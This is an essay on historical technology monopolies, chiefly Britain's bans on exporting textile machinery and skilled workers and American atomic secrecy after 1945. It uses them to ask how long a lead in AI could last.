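# Attempts to keep a technology monopoly through secrecy and resource denial, and what they suggest about AI leads

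## What it means to hold a technology monopoly, and how such monopolies end

A technology monopoly is a period in which only one country or alliance can make or use a technology. The United States had one over the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Governments with a monopoly have usually wanted to keep it, and their two main tools have been secrecy and resource denial. Secrecy means keeping designs, methods and results from rivals, as when American physicists stopped publishing their work on uranium during the Second World War. Resource denial means keeping rivals from the materials, machines or components that the technology needs, as when Britain outlawed the sale of textile machinery abroad. The British law was an early export control, which is a law or agreement that bans the sale of listed goods or know-how to foreigners or requires a license for it.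 How long can a monopoly last, and do these measures prolong it, or would rivals have taken just as long without them?

Much of the current interest in technology monopolies comes from people who study artificial intelligence and want to know whether whoever first builds the most powerful systems could keep them to itself. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) chose the bomb as his reference case because its builders knew its importance from the start, historians have documented it thoroughly, and all five major powers attempted it during the war, which made it "something of a natural experiment". He treats it as an imperfect guide to AI because the differences are large, including that no world war is under way and companies do much of the work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), named after the American bomb project, argues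 that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, defeats its own purpose. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 essay, starts from the erosion of Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors, and examines what would have to be true for AI to break the pattern.

### Measuring a lead

A lead is the time, in months or years, that a follower needs to match what the leader can already do. Economists measure the spread of ordinary technologies similarly. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. One measure it describes is how many years earlier the United States had used a technology as intensively as another country did in a given year. In 1994 Vietnam reached the number of personal computers per head that the United States had in 1980, so it trailed by 14 years. Because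 the unit is always years, one can compare a lag in telephones with a lag in electricity.

They also distinguish between when a technology arrives in a country and how intensively the country then uses it. The average delay before arrival has fallen from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000. But once developing countries have a technology, they still use it only about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

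The history of any technology monopoly therefore needs three dates: the leader's first use; the first copy, when a rival first has a working version; and parity, when a rival can make or use the technology at a scale and quality close to the leader's.

Suppose that country A starts running a new kind of turbine in its power stations in 1900 and bans its sale abroad. In 1906 engineers in country B get a single turbine working, but its parts are fitted by hand and it breaks down every few weeks. B's factories can't produce turbines as good as A's 1900 model until 1915. By then A's turbines are twice as powerful, and B catches up only in 1925. Strictly, A's monopoly ended in 1906, after six years, but its lead lasted until 1925. An observer in 1915 who measured the lead by how long ago A could first do what B had just learned to do would have put it at 15 years.

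Which figure matters depends on what A fears. If even one working specimen in B's hands is dangerous, as with a weapon of mass destruction, the date of the first copy matters most, whereas a country worried about export markets or the size of a rival's fleet will care about parity. A single policy can also delay one date more than the other. For example, one smuggled drawing might be enough for B's engineers to make a copy in 1906, while a ban on precision machine tools holds up its factories for another decade.

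The date a monopoly ended can depend on what counts as a copy. The United States exploded its first fusion bomb in 1952. Ord dates the Soviet one to 1953, but he notes that the 1953 device drew most of its power from fission and that the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. The American lead was therefore either one year or three.

### Five ways a monopoly ends

Technology monopolies have ended when secrets were stolen or leaked, skilled people moved, others rediscovered the technology independently, rivals found a substitute for the denied material or machine, or the leader chose to sell or share the technology. Several of these often happen at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

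Secrets can be stolen or leaked through documents, samples or conversations. Their value to the thief is hard to measure, but *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates it for East Germany by comparing the flow of information from East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989 with productivity in each industrial sector. It estimates that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Relatively few high-quality reports produced most of the gain, so a security service could stop most leaks and still lose most of the valuable information.

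When skilled people move, they take their abilities with them as well as their knowledge. In the 1930s the Berkeley physicist E. O. Lawrence and his group openly published many papers on the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. Yet builders elsewhere often failed until one of Lawrence's students helped them, as Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the decade, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build a cyclotron in Washington.

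Independent rediscovery means that a rival works the technology out for itself, without leaks. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atomic event sets off more than one other, and kept it secret. Over the next six years only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, had the same idea. Then in January 1939 news spread that uranium atoms could split, and according to Ord three physicists or their teams, in America and France, saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. The news had made the idea easier to reach, even though Szilard had kept his secret. A leader can also help rivals by using the technology. Ord counts the fact that an atomic bomb was feasible among the most important secrets of the war, and the Americans revealed it by bombing Hiroshima.

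Resource denial is vulnerable to substitutes, such as another deposit, another machine, or a process that doesn't need the denied item. When Britain and the United States tried to corner uranium, rich ore was scarce, but low-grade ore is too abundant for anyone to control in the long run. Substitutes tend to cost more or work less well, so a ban may still put a rival at a disadvantage after it no longer keeps the rival out.

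Finally, leaders give up monopolies on purpose. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a commercial reason in a guest passage of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argues that a technology is more useful when its owner can deploy it at a larger scale, so a small group will usually sell or lease it to everyone else. War may reverse this incentive, because sales then strengthen an enemy, but even in war he expects coalitions to form and their members to share technology with each other. For example, Britain's long-range missiles, which Ord's table of weapons dates to 1968, were Polaris missiles bought from the United States.

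### Why stolen plans may not be enough

Some of a technology leader's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and cannot get it from drawings and documents. The idea comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used it to argue that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned the craft from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, be uninvented. Anyone who wanted to build them again would have to repeat part of the original invention.

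An episode inside the United States lends this some support. In 1952 the government set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore and gave its designers all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first bombs. Livermore's first two tests failed, one so badly that it left the test tower standing. Dennis, who describes the episode, concedes that it is not a clean experiment, since the newcomers were deliberately trying novel designs and materials. Still, their documents were at least as good as any a spy could have obtained. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

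Rivals' inexperience protects a leader less as a technique matures. When biologists first took up the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory relied on the one technician who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to run it. Once machines do the skilled work, a leader can no longer count on its rivals' inexperience, and denying them the equipment becomes the more promising policy.

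What a rival can do with a stolen plan or a smuggled machine also depends on absorption, its ability to use acquired knowledge or equipment in production. The best evidence on absorption comes from a transfer that the leader wanted to succeed. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to build the "156 Projects", a set of complete industrial clusters in China, and to supply modern machinery and experts who would train Chinese engineers and supervisors. The work was running late when the two governments fell out in 1960 and Soviet aid stopped abruptly, leaving some steel plants with machines and training, some with only machines and others with neither.

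Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed these plants for four decades. The three groups looked alike beforehand and delays decided who got what, so the comparison comes close to an experiment. For about six years, plants that received only machines pulled ahead of those that received nothing. Their advantage then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer detectable. Plants that also received training produced about 20 percent more than the machines-only group within 20 years and about 50 percent more after 40. Only the trained plants developed new steelmaking processes and replaced the Soviet machinery when it became obsolete.

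A smuggler gets only the machines at best. The steel figures may not apply directly to weapons, because a state that puts its best engineers on a single project may learn faster than an ordinary steelworks did. But the result suggests why a rival can build a first copy early and still take a long time to match the leader.

A government can also build its country's capacity to absorb foreign technology, partly through written knowledge. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2024), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, studied Japan in the late nineteenth century, when the government put vast amounts of technical knowledge into written Japanese. Japan's comparative advantage shifted only afterwards towards the industries that could use the new Western techniques. The researchers find the same shift in other countries and colonies where people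 had access to technical writing in their own language, but not elsewhere. This qualifies the argument from tacit knowledge, since a good deal of useful know-how can evidently be written down with effort.

The same rule applies to stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson found that in East Germany it brought the largest gains in the sectors that were already closest to the West German level. It is less clear whether copying is getting easier or harder over time. *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) argues that weapons have become harder to imitate, despite globalisation and cyber espionage, because military technology has become so complex. This disputes the "advantage of backwardness" that many scholars of international relations assume, by which latecomers catch up cheaply on the leader's research. The paper relies on two cases, the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the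 First World War and China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters, which are few for so broad a claim. Fink and colleagues see the first signs that poorer countries are closing the gap in the use of civilian technologies newer than 2000. Both may be right, since imitating a stealth fighter is much harder than buying a mobile phone.

### How much of a delay the policy caused

Saying that a ban delayed a rival by ten years means comparing what happened with what would have happened to the same rival in the same years without the ban. Political scientists routinely judge causes this way, as Fearon observed in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991), although the method's standing is unclear. The delay a policy caused is the actual lag minus the lag that would have occurred anyway. Archives can supply the actual lag, but the other figure is an estimate that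 has to account for everything else that holds a country back, including low demand, poverty and war.

In the turbine example, if country B was too poor to build power stations before 1912, it would have trailed by at least 12 years even without the ban, so the ban can account for at most 13 of the 25 years it took to reach parity.

The spinning jenny, an eighteenth-century machine that let one worker spin several threads at once, caught on in Britain but not in France, and British law came to forbid the export of such machines. In *The Industrial Revolution in miniature*, Allen calculates that wages were so much higher relative to the price of capital in Britain that the jenny was profitable there but not in France or India. Under other assumptions about working hours, it would have been profitable in France too. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese argue instead that buying a jenny made sense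 only if sales then grew enough to cover its cost, which for some time happened only in England. Neither explanation of why the French held back depends on the export ban.

People can also underestimate the effect of secrecy. If a rival produces its first copy in four years, secrecy seems to have failed, but without it the rival might have needed only two. Denying a rival resources, however, can shorten its lag if the rival's government responds by funding an industry whose products it would otherwise have imported.

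### The well-known cases as a sample

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed that picking cases by outcome can change a study's conclusions. She retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and each time she reached a different conclusion from the original.

The famous technology monopolies are a biased sample. People remember them largely because they broke, often with spies and trials involved, while a secret that nobody stole leaves little for historians to find. These cases can teach a good deal about how monopolies break but very little about how often they do. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because governments guard technologies that are valuable and hard to make, and a technology that spreads within months is never called a monopoly.

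Estimates of how long a technology lead lasts depend heavily on which cases are sampled. In Bostrom's historical examples, as Grace summarizes them, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Fink and colleagues estimate an average adoption lag of 41 years. Bostrom looked at races, in which a capable rival was already competing, while Fink and colleagues included every country for which they had data, even those that had neither the money nor the wish to compete.

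## Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery and skilled workers, 1718–1843

Britain was the first country to spin cotton by machine on a large scale, and for more than a century its governments tried to stop the machines, and the people who could build and run them, from leaving the country. In 1718, half a century before the major cotton inventions, Parliament made it a crime to lure skilled workers abroad. It lifted the last controls on exporting machinery in 1843, by which time mills in France, Belgium and the United States had been using British designs for decades.

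Spinning means drawing loose fibre out thin, twisting it into yarn and winding the yarn up. At a spinning wheel, one person usually made one thread at a time. James Hargreaves's jenny, from the mid-1760s, drew and twisted many threads together, but the worker had to stop and wind them before drawing the next length. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, which drew the fibre out between pairs of rollers and twisted and wound it without a pause, so a water wheel could drive it. David Jeremy explains in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973) that continuous spinning was faster, while the stop-and-start method strained the thread less and so could make finer yarn. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined Arkwright's rollers with a moving carriage like the jenny's. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785 to mechanise weaving, but it was of little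 use until it could stop itself when the shuttle jammed among the threads.

Textile machines were worth guarding because they cut costs so far that hand workers could not compete for long. For example, a hand lacemaker made five meshes a minute, according to *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon, 2023), a history of British workers on the Continent. The machine that John Heathcoat patented in 1809 made 1,000, and by 1836 improved versions made 30,000. The price of lace in France fell from 45 francs a metre in 1815 to less than half a franc in 1850.

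### The laws and their penalties

Parliament banned the export of stocking-knitting frames in 1695, with a £40 fine for offenders. The Act of 1718, which some historians date to 1719, applied to skilled workers. Bensimon connects it with the Scottish financier John Law, who had recruited 200 to 300 people, including wives and apprentices, to work in France. A government notice of 1814, transcribed in Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014), lists the penalties. Anyone who enticed a metalworker, clockmaker, wool worker or other artisan to a foreign country faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison, or twelve months for a second offence. An artisan already working abroad had six months to come home after a warning from a British ambassador or consul. If he did not return, he forfeited his land and goods in Britain, could no longer inherit there, and became an alien.

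In 1749 Parliament raised the penalty for recruiters to £500 and a year in prison for each worker enticed, and to £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence. The same Act banned the export of tools used in making wool and silk. Offenders forfeited the tools and were fined £200. A ship's captain who knowingly carried the tools, or a customs officer who knowingly let them through, was fined £100, and the officer could never hold public office again. Half of the money went to whoever brought the case.

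Parliament extended the export ban to cotton machinery in 1774, about ten years after Hargreaves built his first jenny. It passed further Acts in 1781, 1785 and 1786, and one on calico printing in 1782. When The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, summarised the law in 1817, the ban covered any machine or tool used in making cotton, iron or steel, any part of one, and "any models or plans thereof". Parliament also protected other trades, including papermaking, glass, pottery and leather, and in 1799 it extended the rules against luring workers abroad to cover coal miners. Jeremy counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799. By the end of the century, anyone who exported a machine risked a year in prison as well as the £200 fine, but the fine for luring away one worker was higher, at £500.

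The enticement laws applied only to countries outside the King's dominions, so a spinner could lawfully leave for Pennsylvania until the American colonies became independent.

### Enforcement by customs and the Board of Trade

The Board of Trade, the government committee responsible for commerce, coordinated the effort to stop machines and workers from leaving. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) examined its minutes and letters, Privy Council papers and customs records of seizures. He found that officials were very ingenious, but that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

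Workers were harder to stop than machines, because a port officer could not tell by looking whether a passenger was a cotton spinner or a farm labourer. From 1795, foreign ships had to give a port officer a list of passengers and their occupations before sailing. Garmon's *Economic Independence and the Encouragement of Manufactures* reports that officials at first applied this rule so strictly that few foreign ships could leave. An Act of 1803 limited how many emigrants each ship could carry, and during the War of 1812 against the United States an emigrating manufacturer could face trial for treason. But artisans travelled under false names, and the six government departments that shared responsibility for the rules disagreed about who counted as an artisan. More than 100,000 people left Ulster alone for the United States between 1783 and 1812.

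Some emigrants lied to get out of Britain. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, wrote to his mother in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got away without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line from a satirical poem that blames the person who demands such an oath.

Machines were bulky but easy to disguise. Exporters took them apart and either labelled the pieces as farm equipment or hid them in bales of raw cotton. Officers who found the pieces often could not tell whether the law covered them. Other exporters shipped machinery through Ireland, where the rules were looser. In 1822 an informer known as "Bill" told the Board of Trade that packages of machinery went to Rye, on the south coast, and that fishermen took them across the Channel from there.

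Witnesses told Parliament in 1824 that smugglers would deliver a machine to northern France for a fee of 15 to 20 percent of its value. At that rate, the ban worked like a modest export tax. French manufacturers could still get British machines, though the added cost must have discouraged those with thin profits.

The government also weakened its own policy. It let Boulton and Watt, the steam engine makers, export regularly through the wars with France, and it exempted the cards used to comb out fibres, to relieve unemployment among their makers. Because emigrants faced the loss of their nationality and property, workers who regretted leaving dared not come back. Officials sometimes tried inducements instead of penalties. In 1812, when unemployed arms workers in Birmingham wanted to take their tools to America, the Board suggested that the government's weapons department find them contracts.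 Bensimon, drawing on Jeremy's work, reports that the Board had made only limited efforts to block departures up to about 1807 and had largely stopped trying by 1812.

This evidence probably understates what the laws achieved. The historian J. R. Harris, who studied eighteenth-century French industrial spies, insisted that the laws had some force. Several of the spies clearly feared arrest, and the authorities caught some of their relatives and recruits. Official archives are also more likely to record the laws' failures than the workers who stayed home because they feared a £500 fine or the confiscation of their cottages. Harris traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800, or roughly eleven a year, which is few for a country so close and so eager to hire them.

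Mill owners also swore workers to secrecy, kept strangers out, and built mills with small windows and high walls. Workers had a reason to cooperate, because teaching foreigners would eventually lower their own wages. One Norfolk manufacturer let foreigners in, expecting that the sight of a very complicated machine would discourage them from copying it.

### How the machines got out

America obtained the jenny lawfully, about ten years after its invention. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774, a departure recorded in British government emigration returns, and within a year he had built the first known jenny in Philadelphia. In April 1775 a Philadelphia magazine printed a drawing of another, by Christopher Tully. That jenny had so many improvements on Hargreaves's patent that Jeremy considers it close to the most sophisticated jennies of nineteenth-century England.

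By contrast, when a spinning mule reached Philadelphia from England in 1783, Hague failed to assemble it. He was evidently a capable mechanic, but he had left England five years before Crompton finished his first mule. He had the machine but lacked the tacit knowledge, or practical know-how, of someone who had seen a mule at work. Jeremy concludes that when a technology is first introduced, an informed mechanic has to come with the equipment. Hague's failure would be weak evidence for this by itself, because parts might have been missing or damaged.

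Samuel Slater's career is the better evidence, because he brought knowledge of the machinery to America but no machine. He had learned the trade as an apprentice in a Derbyshire mill that used Arkwright's system. He left for America after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a man named Hague a premium for his work on textile machinery. By the end of 1790, 21 years after Arkwright's patent, Slater had water frames spinning cotton in Rhode Island. In the same year, William Pollard of Philadelphia petitioned for an American patent on a water frame. His design included two improvements that English mechanics had made since 1769. However, it apparently had only two pairs of rollers to Arkwright's four, so it could not have drawn the fibre out as far.

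American mills that copied British machinery did not immediately match British mills. Henry Wansey, a cloth manufacturer from Wiltshire, visited a cotton mill in New York in 1794 and found 12 or 14 workmen from Manchester and machinery built on the spot from British models. The looms had a spring shuttle that he had only recently adopted himself, yet he judged the cloth much inferior to what Americans bought from Britain. Garmon notes that Wansey had reason to disparage a competitor, but later events supported his judgment. The Society for Establishing Useful Manufactures, a large factory venture backed by Alexander Hamilton, imported British methods without adapting them and collapsed in 1796.

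The Philadelphia region was still behind in 1820. From that year's census, Jeremy could identify the type of about a fifth of the region's 28,000 spindles. Of these, 48 percent were on jennies, a machine more than fifty years old, and only 14 percent were on mules. The comparison is less damning for wool, since woollen yarn needed the stop-and-start method, but a woollen manufacturer would still have preferred mules if he could afford them and find people to work them.

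Americans depended less on immigrants for the power loom. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills in 1810–11 and came away with the design. Jeremy ranks the visit among the most effective industrial espionage in the early textile mills. Lowell had never been a mechanic, but New England now had its own mechanics, and in 1814 he and one of them, Paul Moody, had a loom working at Waltham, Massachusetts. That spring, three other power looms were for sale or inspection in Philadelphia. One, owned by Thomas Siddall, had the vital device that stopped the loom when the shuttle jammed. An English engineer in the city recognised the device as one the Scotsman Robert Miller had patented in 1796, so this one improvement had taken 18 years to cross the Atlantic. Siddall had many ties to immigrant families from Lancashire.

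The movement of skilled workers to the Continent was larger, and governments took part in it. John Holker, a Lancashire man who had fought for the exiled Stuart dynasty and fled to France, settled in Rouen in 1751 and advised the French government on industry for more than 25 years. He arranged for English workers to join him illegally. In 1771 his son brought back a spinning jenny from Lancashire, and water frames followed.

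Lieven Bauwens, a businessman from French-ruled Ghent, recruited workers in England in the late 1790s. In 1798–99 a British court tried him and his associates for industrial espionage and for enticing workers. They had allegedly told the workers they were going to Hamburg. The judge warned that if foreigners took the country's manufactures, "Alas, all is over". Within a few years, Bauwens had spinning mules running in Ghent.

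William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, did more than either man to build an industry abroad. After spells in Sweden and Russia, he settled in 1798 in Verviers, a wool town in what is now Belgium, and in 1807 he opened a workshop in Liège that made carding and spinning machines. His firm had the protected French market to itself while the war lasted. In 1817 he and his son John opened a works with its own mines, coke ovens and machine shops. It employed more than 2,000 people by the late 1830s. Continental buyers could now order machines from Liège instead of having them smuggled out of Britain.

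Lace machines spread quickly when their operators took them abroad. In 1816, seven years after Heathcoat patented his lace machine and a year after Britain and France made peace, three Nottingham lacemakers reputedly smuggled one to Calais. There they could sell lace in France without paying its 30 to 35 percent tariff, and still get thread, spare parts and new patterns from England. A British manufacturer who toured France and Belgium estimated that they had about 2,000 lace machines by 1832. The English Midlands had about 4,000 in 1829.

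Skilled workers mattered just as much in iron. Georges Dufaud, a French ironmaster, toured the Cyfarthfa works in Wales in 1817, when British methods were perhaps 35 years ahead of French ones, and then built a modern works at Fourchambault. He brought in about fifty British workers and complained bitterly about their wages. At a government inquiry in 1829, he explained that he kept them because his French workers, though paid less, wasted so much fuel and iron that they cost him more. He said he had hired the French workers at 22 to 25, too late to learn the skill, but he expected their children to be as good as the English. On that view, replacing imported skill took about a generation, even with good equipment.

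### Drawings or a full-size machine

In 1824 and 1825 two parliamentary committees asked British engineers and manufacturers what a foreigner would need to copy the new textile machinery. Henry Maudslay, who led the London engineers, thought the French could do it from the drawings in encyclopaedias. The manufacturers of Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk disagreed strongly. They said that a scale model would not be enough and that a perfect copy would require a full-size "pattern machine". The Manchester millwright William Fairbairn was less sure that even a full-size machine would be enough. He testified that the French had already obtained English machines, but "they have failed in setting them to work".

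Each side's answer suited its interests. The London engineers wanted to sell machines abroad, and a ban on exporting them was pointless if drawings were enough. The cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the ban, which protected them if a rival needed the machine itself. Jeremy explains the disagreement more charitably, suggesting that the witnesses were generalising from different workshops. Few London engineers had built textile machinery, and Maudslay had pioneered precision metal-cutting tools that let a good mechanic make accurate parts from a drawing. Machine building around Manchester relied more on handwork. A single spinning machine there drew on a spindle maker, a roller maker, a bobbin turner, a founder, a tinsmith and a flyer maker, each with skills that no drawing recorded.

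Jeremy thinks both were right, but about different stages. While a technology is new to a country, someone who knows it has to come with it. Once local mechanics have adopted and adapted the system, they can pick up later improvements from books, drawings or samples, and he thinks the Americans were reaching this point by the 1820s. Lowell's loom fits this pattern. On this view, a ban on machines and plans did least when a rival was starting out, because the rival could not yet use them, and came too late once the rival had trained its own mechanics. Between those points a ban could slow a country down, but it would need to stop drawings as well as machines.

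### The repeal debate

The economist J. R. McCulloch opened the case for repeal in the *Edinburgh Review* in January 1824. He asked why artisans should have to stay in Britain if they thought they could do better elsewhere. He also thought the controls were ineffective, and expected low Continental wages and foreign languages to keep most workers at home even without a ban. The radical MP Joseph Hume took up the cause in the Commons and pointed out that a gentleman could spend his whole fortune in France while a poor man could not take his skill there. William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade, added that many emigrants would gladly have come home if the law had not made them outlaws.

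In June 1824 Parliament repealed the ban on skilled workers emigrating. Machine makers also wanted to be free to sell their machines abroad, but textile manufacturers feared foreign competition and fought hard to keep the ban on exporting machinery. From 1825 the Board of Trade could license machinery exports at its discretion. Hume's campaign against the ban collapsed in the depression of 1826.

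Britain now let its mechanics go but held back the machines they built. Hume remarked in 1826 that it would be wiser to do the reverse. By 1833, 150 men were building the frames of lace machines in Calais alone, according to a letter in a Nottingham newspaper, evidently from a maker of lace machinery. The writer added that perhaps 300 workmen in England made such machinery for export, and warned that they would join their friends in France if the government stopped the exports.

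Gravener Henson, a leader of the Nottingham stocking knitters, toured the ports looking for machine smugglers and seized a shipment bound for France, but the merchant took him to court and won.

In 1832 Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early calculating machines, made the fullest argument for free export. He thought the ban sacrificed the machine makers, who were more skilled and better paid, to the machine users, and did little to protect the users. He imagined two manufacturers selling in the same market, one in a rich country with good machinery and one in a poor country with bad machinery. The rich country's manufacturer improves his machine and cuts his price slightly, and the price cut is his rival's first sign that anything has changed. The rival tries working harder, then tries to deduce the improvement from the cloth, and finally travels abroad to question workmen,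 some of whom deceive him. Even with perfect drawings, he has to build the machine himself, at greater cost and less well. Even if this takes only two or three years, the leader has by then recovered much of his outlay and can cut his price again.

Babbage attributed Britain's lead to steady improvement, with export bans mattering little. He quoted a witness who said that a cotton manufacturer who had left Manchester seven years earlier would be driven out of business by those who had stayed. He added that machine makers served their nearest customers first, and that London firms charged foreigners 5 to 25 percent extra, partly because they had to send a good workman to install the machine and might not get him back. By this reasoning, British mills would always have the newest equipment, even under free trade.

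The argument depends on the leader continuing to improve faster than the follower can learn, which British industry did for a time. But the opinion Babbage took from the 1825 committee, that Britain would keep its superiority "for ages", proved too hopeful. Britain's share of the combined manufacturing output of Britain, France, Germany and the United States fell from 45 percent in 1825–34 to 35 percent in 1875–84. According to Bensimon, by 1870 parts of Continental industry were starting to compete with British firms, had trained their own workforces, and no longer depended on British engineers. If that marks parity, it came about a century after Arkwright's patent and a generation after Parliament abandoned the bans.

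Between 1825 and 1843 the Board of Trade received 2,098 applications for export licences, many of them for textile machines bound for Europe, and rejected only about 10 percent. It readily approved exports to places that posed no threat, such as India, Egypt and New Zealand, and scrutinised those to Europe and the United States more closely. Some exporters may have used smugglers instead of applying. By 1841 exporters could ship machine tools, the equipment for making machines, more or less freely, although exports of many of the machines made with them were still restricted.

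In 1841 a Commons committee recommended repealing the ban on exporting machinery, arguing that workers were already free to emigrate, that foreigners were building more of their own machines, and that the ban hurt British inventors. William Gladstone, then president of the Board of Trade, got the repeal through Parliament in August 1843. By then the campaign against the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain, had won the manufacturers over to free trade, and they no longer supported the ban.

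### How much delay the bans caused

France had the spinning jenny in 1771, but Allen cites estimates that it had only about 900 of them around 1790, when England had about 20,000. He calculates that, because of the gap in wages, buying a jenny returned about 38 percent a year in England but only 2.5 percent in France, and would have lost money in India. The export ban cannot explain why France used so few, since French officials had the machine and promoted it.

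Access to machinery was not the only factor in how quickly manufacturers adopted it. After 1825 the Board of Trade usually allowed machinery exports to India, so Indian manufacturers had easier access than French ones, yet mechanised spinning took hold in India only in the 1850s. Calais lacemakers moved to steam-powered factories later than their Nottingham competitors, and historians usually blame the cost of coal and spun cotton, which Calais had to import from Britain.

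British competition probably held back foreign spinning mills more than British law did. While cheap British yarn was on sale everywhere, few people abroad had reason to set up a mill, even if they could get the machines. That changed during the Napoleonic Wars, when the French Empire shut out British goods. Smugglers still brought them in, but the short crossings to northern France became dangerous, and much of the trade moved to longer routes through southern Europe. Northern regions therefore gained more protection from British yarn than southern ones, for reasons unrelated to their own industry.

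Réka Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018) used this difference as a natural experiment and found that regions that gained more protection between 1803 and 1815 added more mechanised spinning capacity. The predicted difference in spindles per head between regions at the 75th and 25th percentiles of the rise in trade costs was about as large as the average region's whole capacity at the end of the blockade. The better-protected regions still had higher industrial output per head in the second half of the nineteenth century, though not later. A 2014 draft by Juhász adds that in 1850 France and Belgium, both part of the French Empire before 1815, had larger cotton spinning industries than Continental countries that had lacked this protection.

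Her study measures the effect of keeping out British yarn and does not directly test the machinery ban. But it implies that a country with access to the machines could still fail to adopt them until something kept British products out. Cockerill's Belgian business grew fastest behind the same barrier. The American power looms of 1814 appeared while war was cutting off British cloth and British penalties for emigration were at their harshest.

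The bans are more likely to have mattered in America, where wages were high and demand for machinery was strong. From 1787, societies in several states offered rewards for it. The water frame took 21 years to arrive, but the enticement laws did not apply to the colonies, and war disrupted the movement of workers and machines from 1775 to 1783. The laws could therefore have caused at most about seven years of the delay, from the peace of 1783 to Slater's mill in 1790. They probably caused less, since America had so few machine builders that it would have needed time to learn even with Britain's help.

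The shortage of machine shops and mechanics abroad is often offered as a rival explanation to the bans for why other countries lagged, but mechanics were scarce there partly because Britain punished those who recruited them. The best evidence that this worked is that after Britain stopped in 1824, British workers went to the Continent in thousands, compared with roughly eleven a year to France in the eighteenth century. Much of that rise had other causes. Peace had reopened the Channel in 1815, and the expiry of Heathcoat's patent in 1823 set off a boom in lace and then a fall in wages that pushed lacemakers to Calais. Many of the later migrants were also railway labourers, whom the old laws were never meant to stop. Still, the laws on people probably delayed Britain's rivals more than the laws on machines did, because a smuggler could deliver a machine for a fee of a fifth of its price but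 could not supply a skilled worker like Samuel Slater.

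## American atomic secrecy, 1945–49

The American atomic monopoly lasted from the first test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, to the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. Britain had tried to guard machines that ran in hundreds of private mills, whereas the American government had paid for the plants that made the bomb and could fence and guard them. But officials disagreed about whether the monopoly rested on knowledge, industrial plant or uranium, and so about what was worth guarding.

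### The two routes to a bomb

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, either uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactors running on natural uranium and is easier to extract because engineers can do it chemically. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, used both methods, separating uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and making plutonium at Hanford, Washington. By Ord's breakdown, Oak Ridge took 60 percent of the money, Hanford 20 percent, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos 4 percent. The programme cost $1.83 billion up to the end of the war and employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

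A spy who copied every drawing at Los Alamos would therefore have saved his country only a small part of the cost of building a bomb. Ord cautions that cost understates the difficulty of the scientific work, which depended on a few very able people, and that more money could not quickly have added to their number. But a rival with perfect information would still have had to find uranium and build plants on a huge scale.

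### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* said the project had to be "even more drastically guarded" than other secret war work. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the army wanted to hide Allied interest in the bomb from Germany and Japan so that they would not speed up their own work and the weapon would come as a surprise.

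Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, finds that Groves wanted to hide as much as he could from every other country, which would leave the United States alone with the bomb when the war ended (Shapin 2021, reviewing Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*). Groves counted the Soviet Union among the countries to keep out, though it was an ally. Wellerstein thinks he also meant Britain, which had wound down its own bomb project and sent its scientists to join the American one. Project leaders hid the bomb from Congress too, because politicians who learned what it cost might have stopped paying for it. By Groves's count, officials had formally told seven congressmen by the time the work neared its end. Roosevelt did not tell his vice-president, Harry Truman, who learned of the bomb only after he became president.

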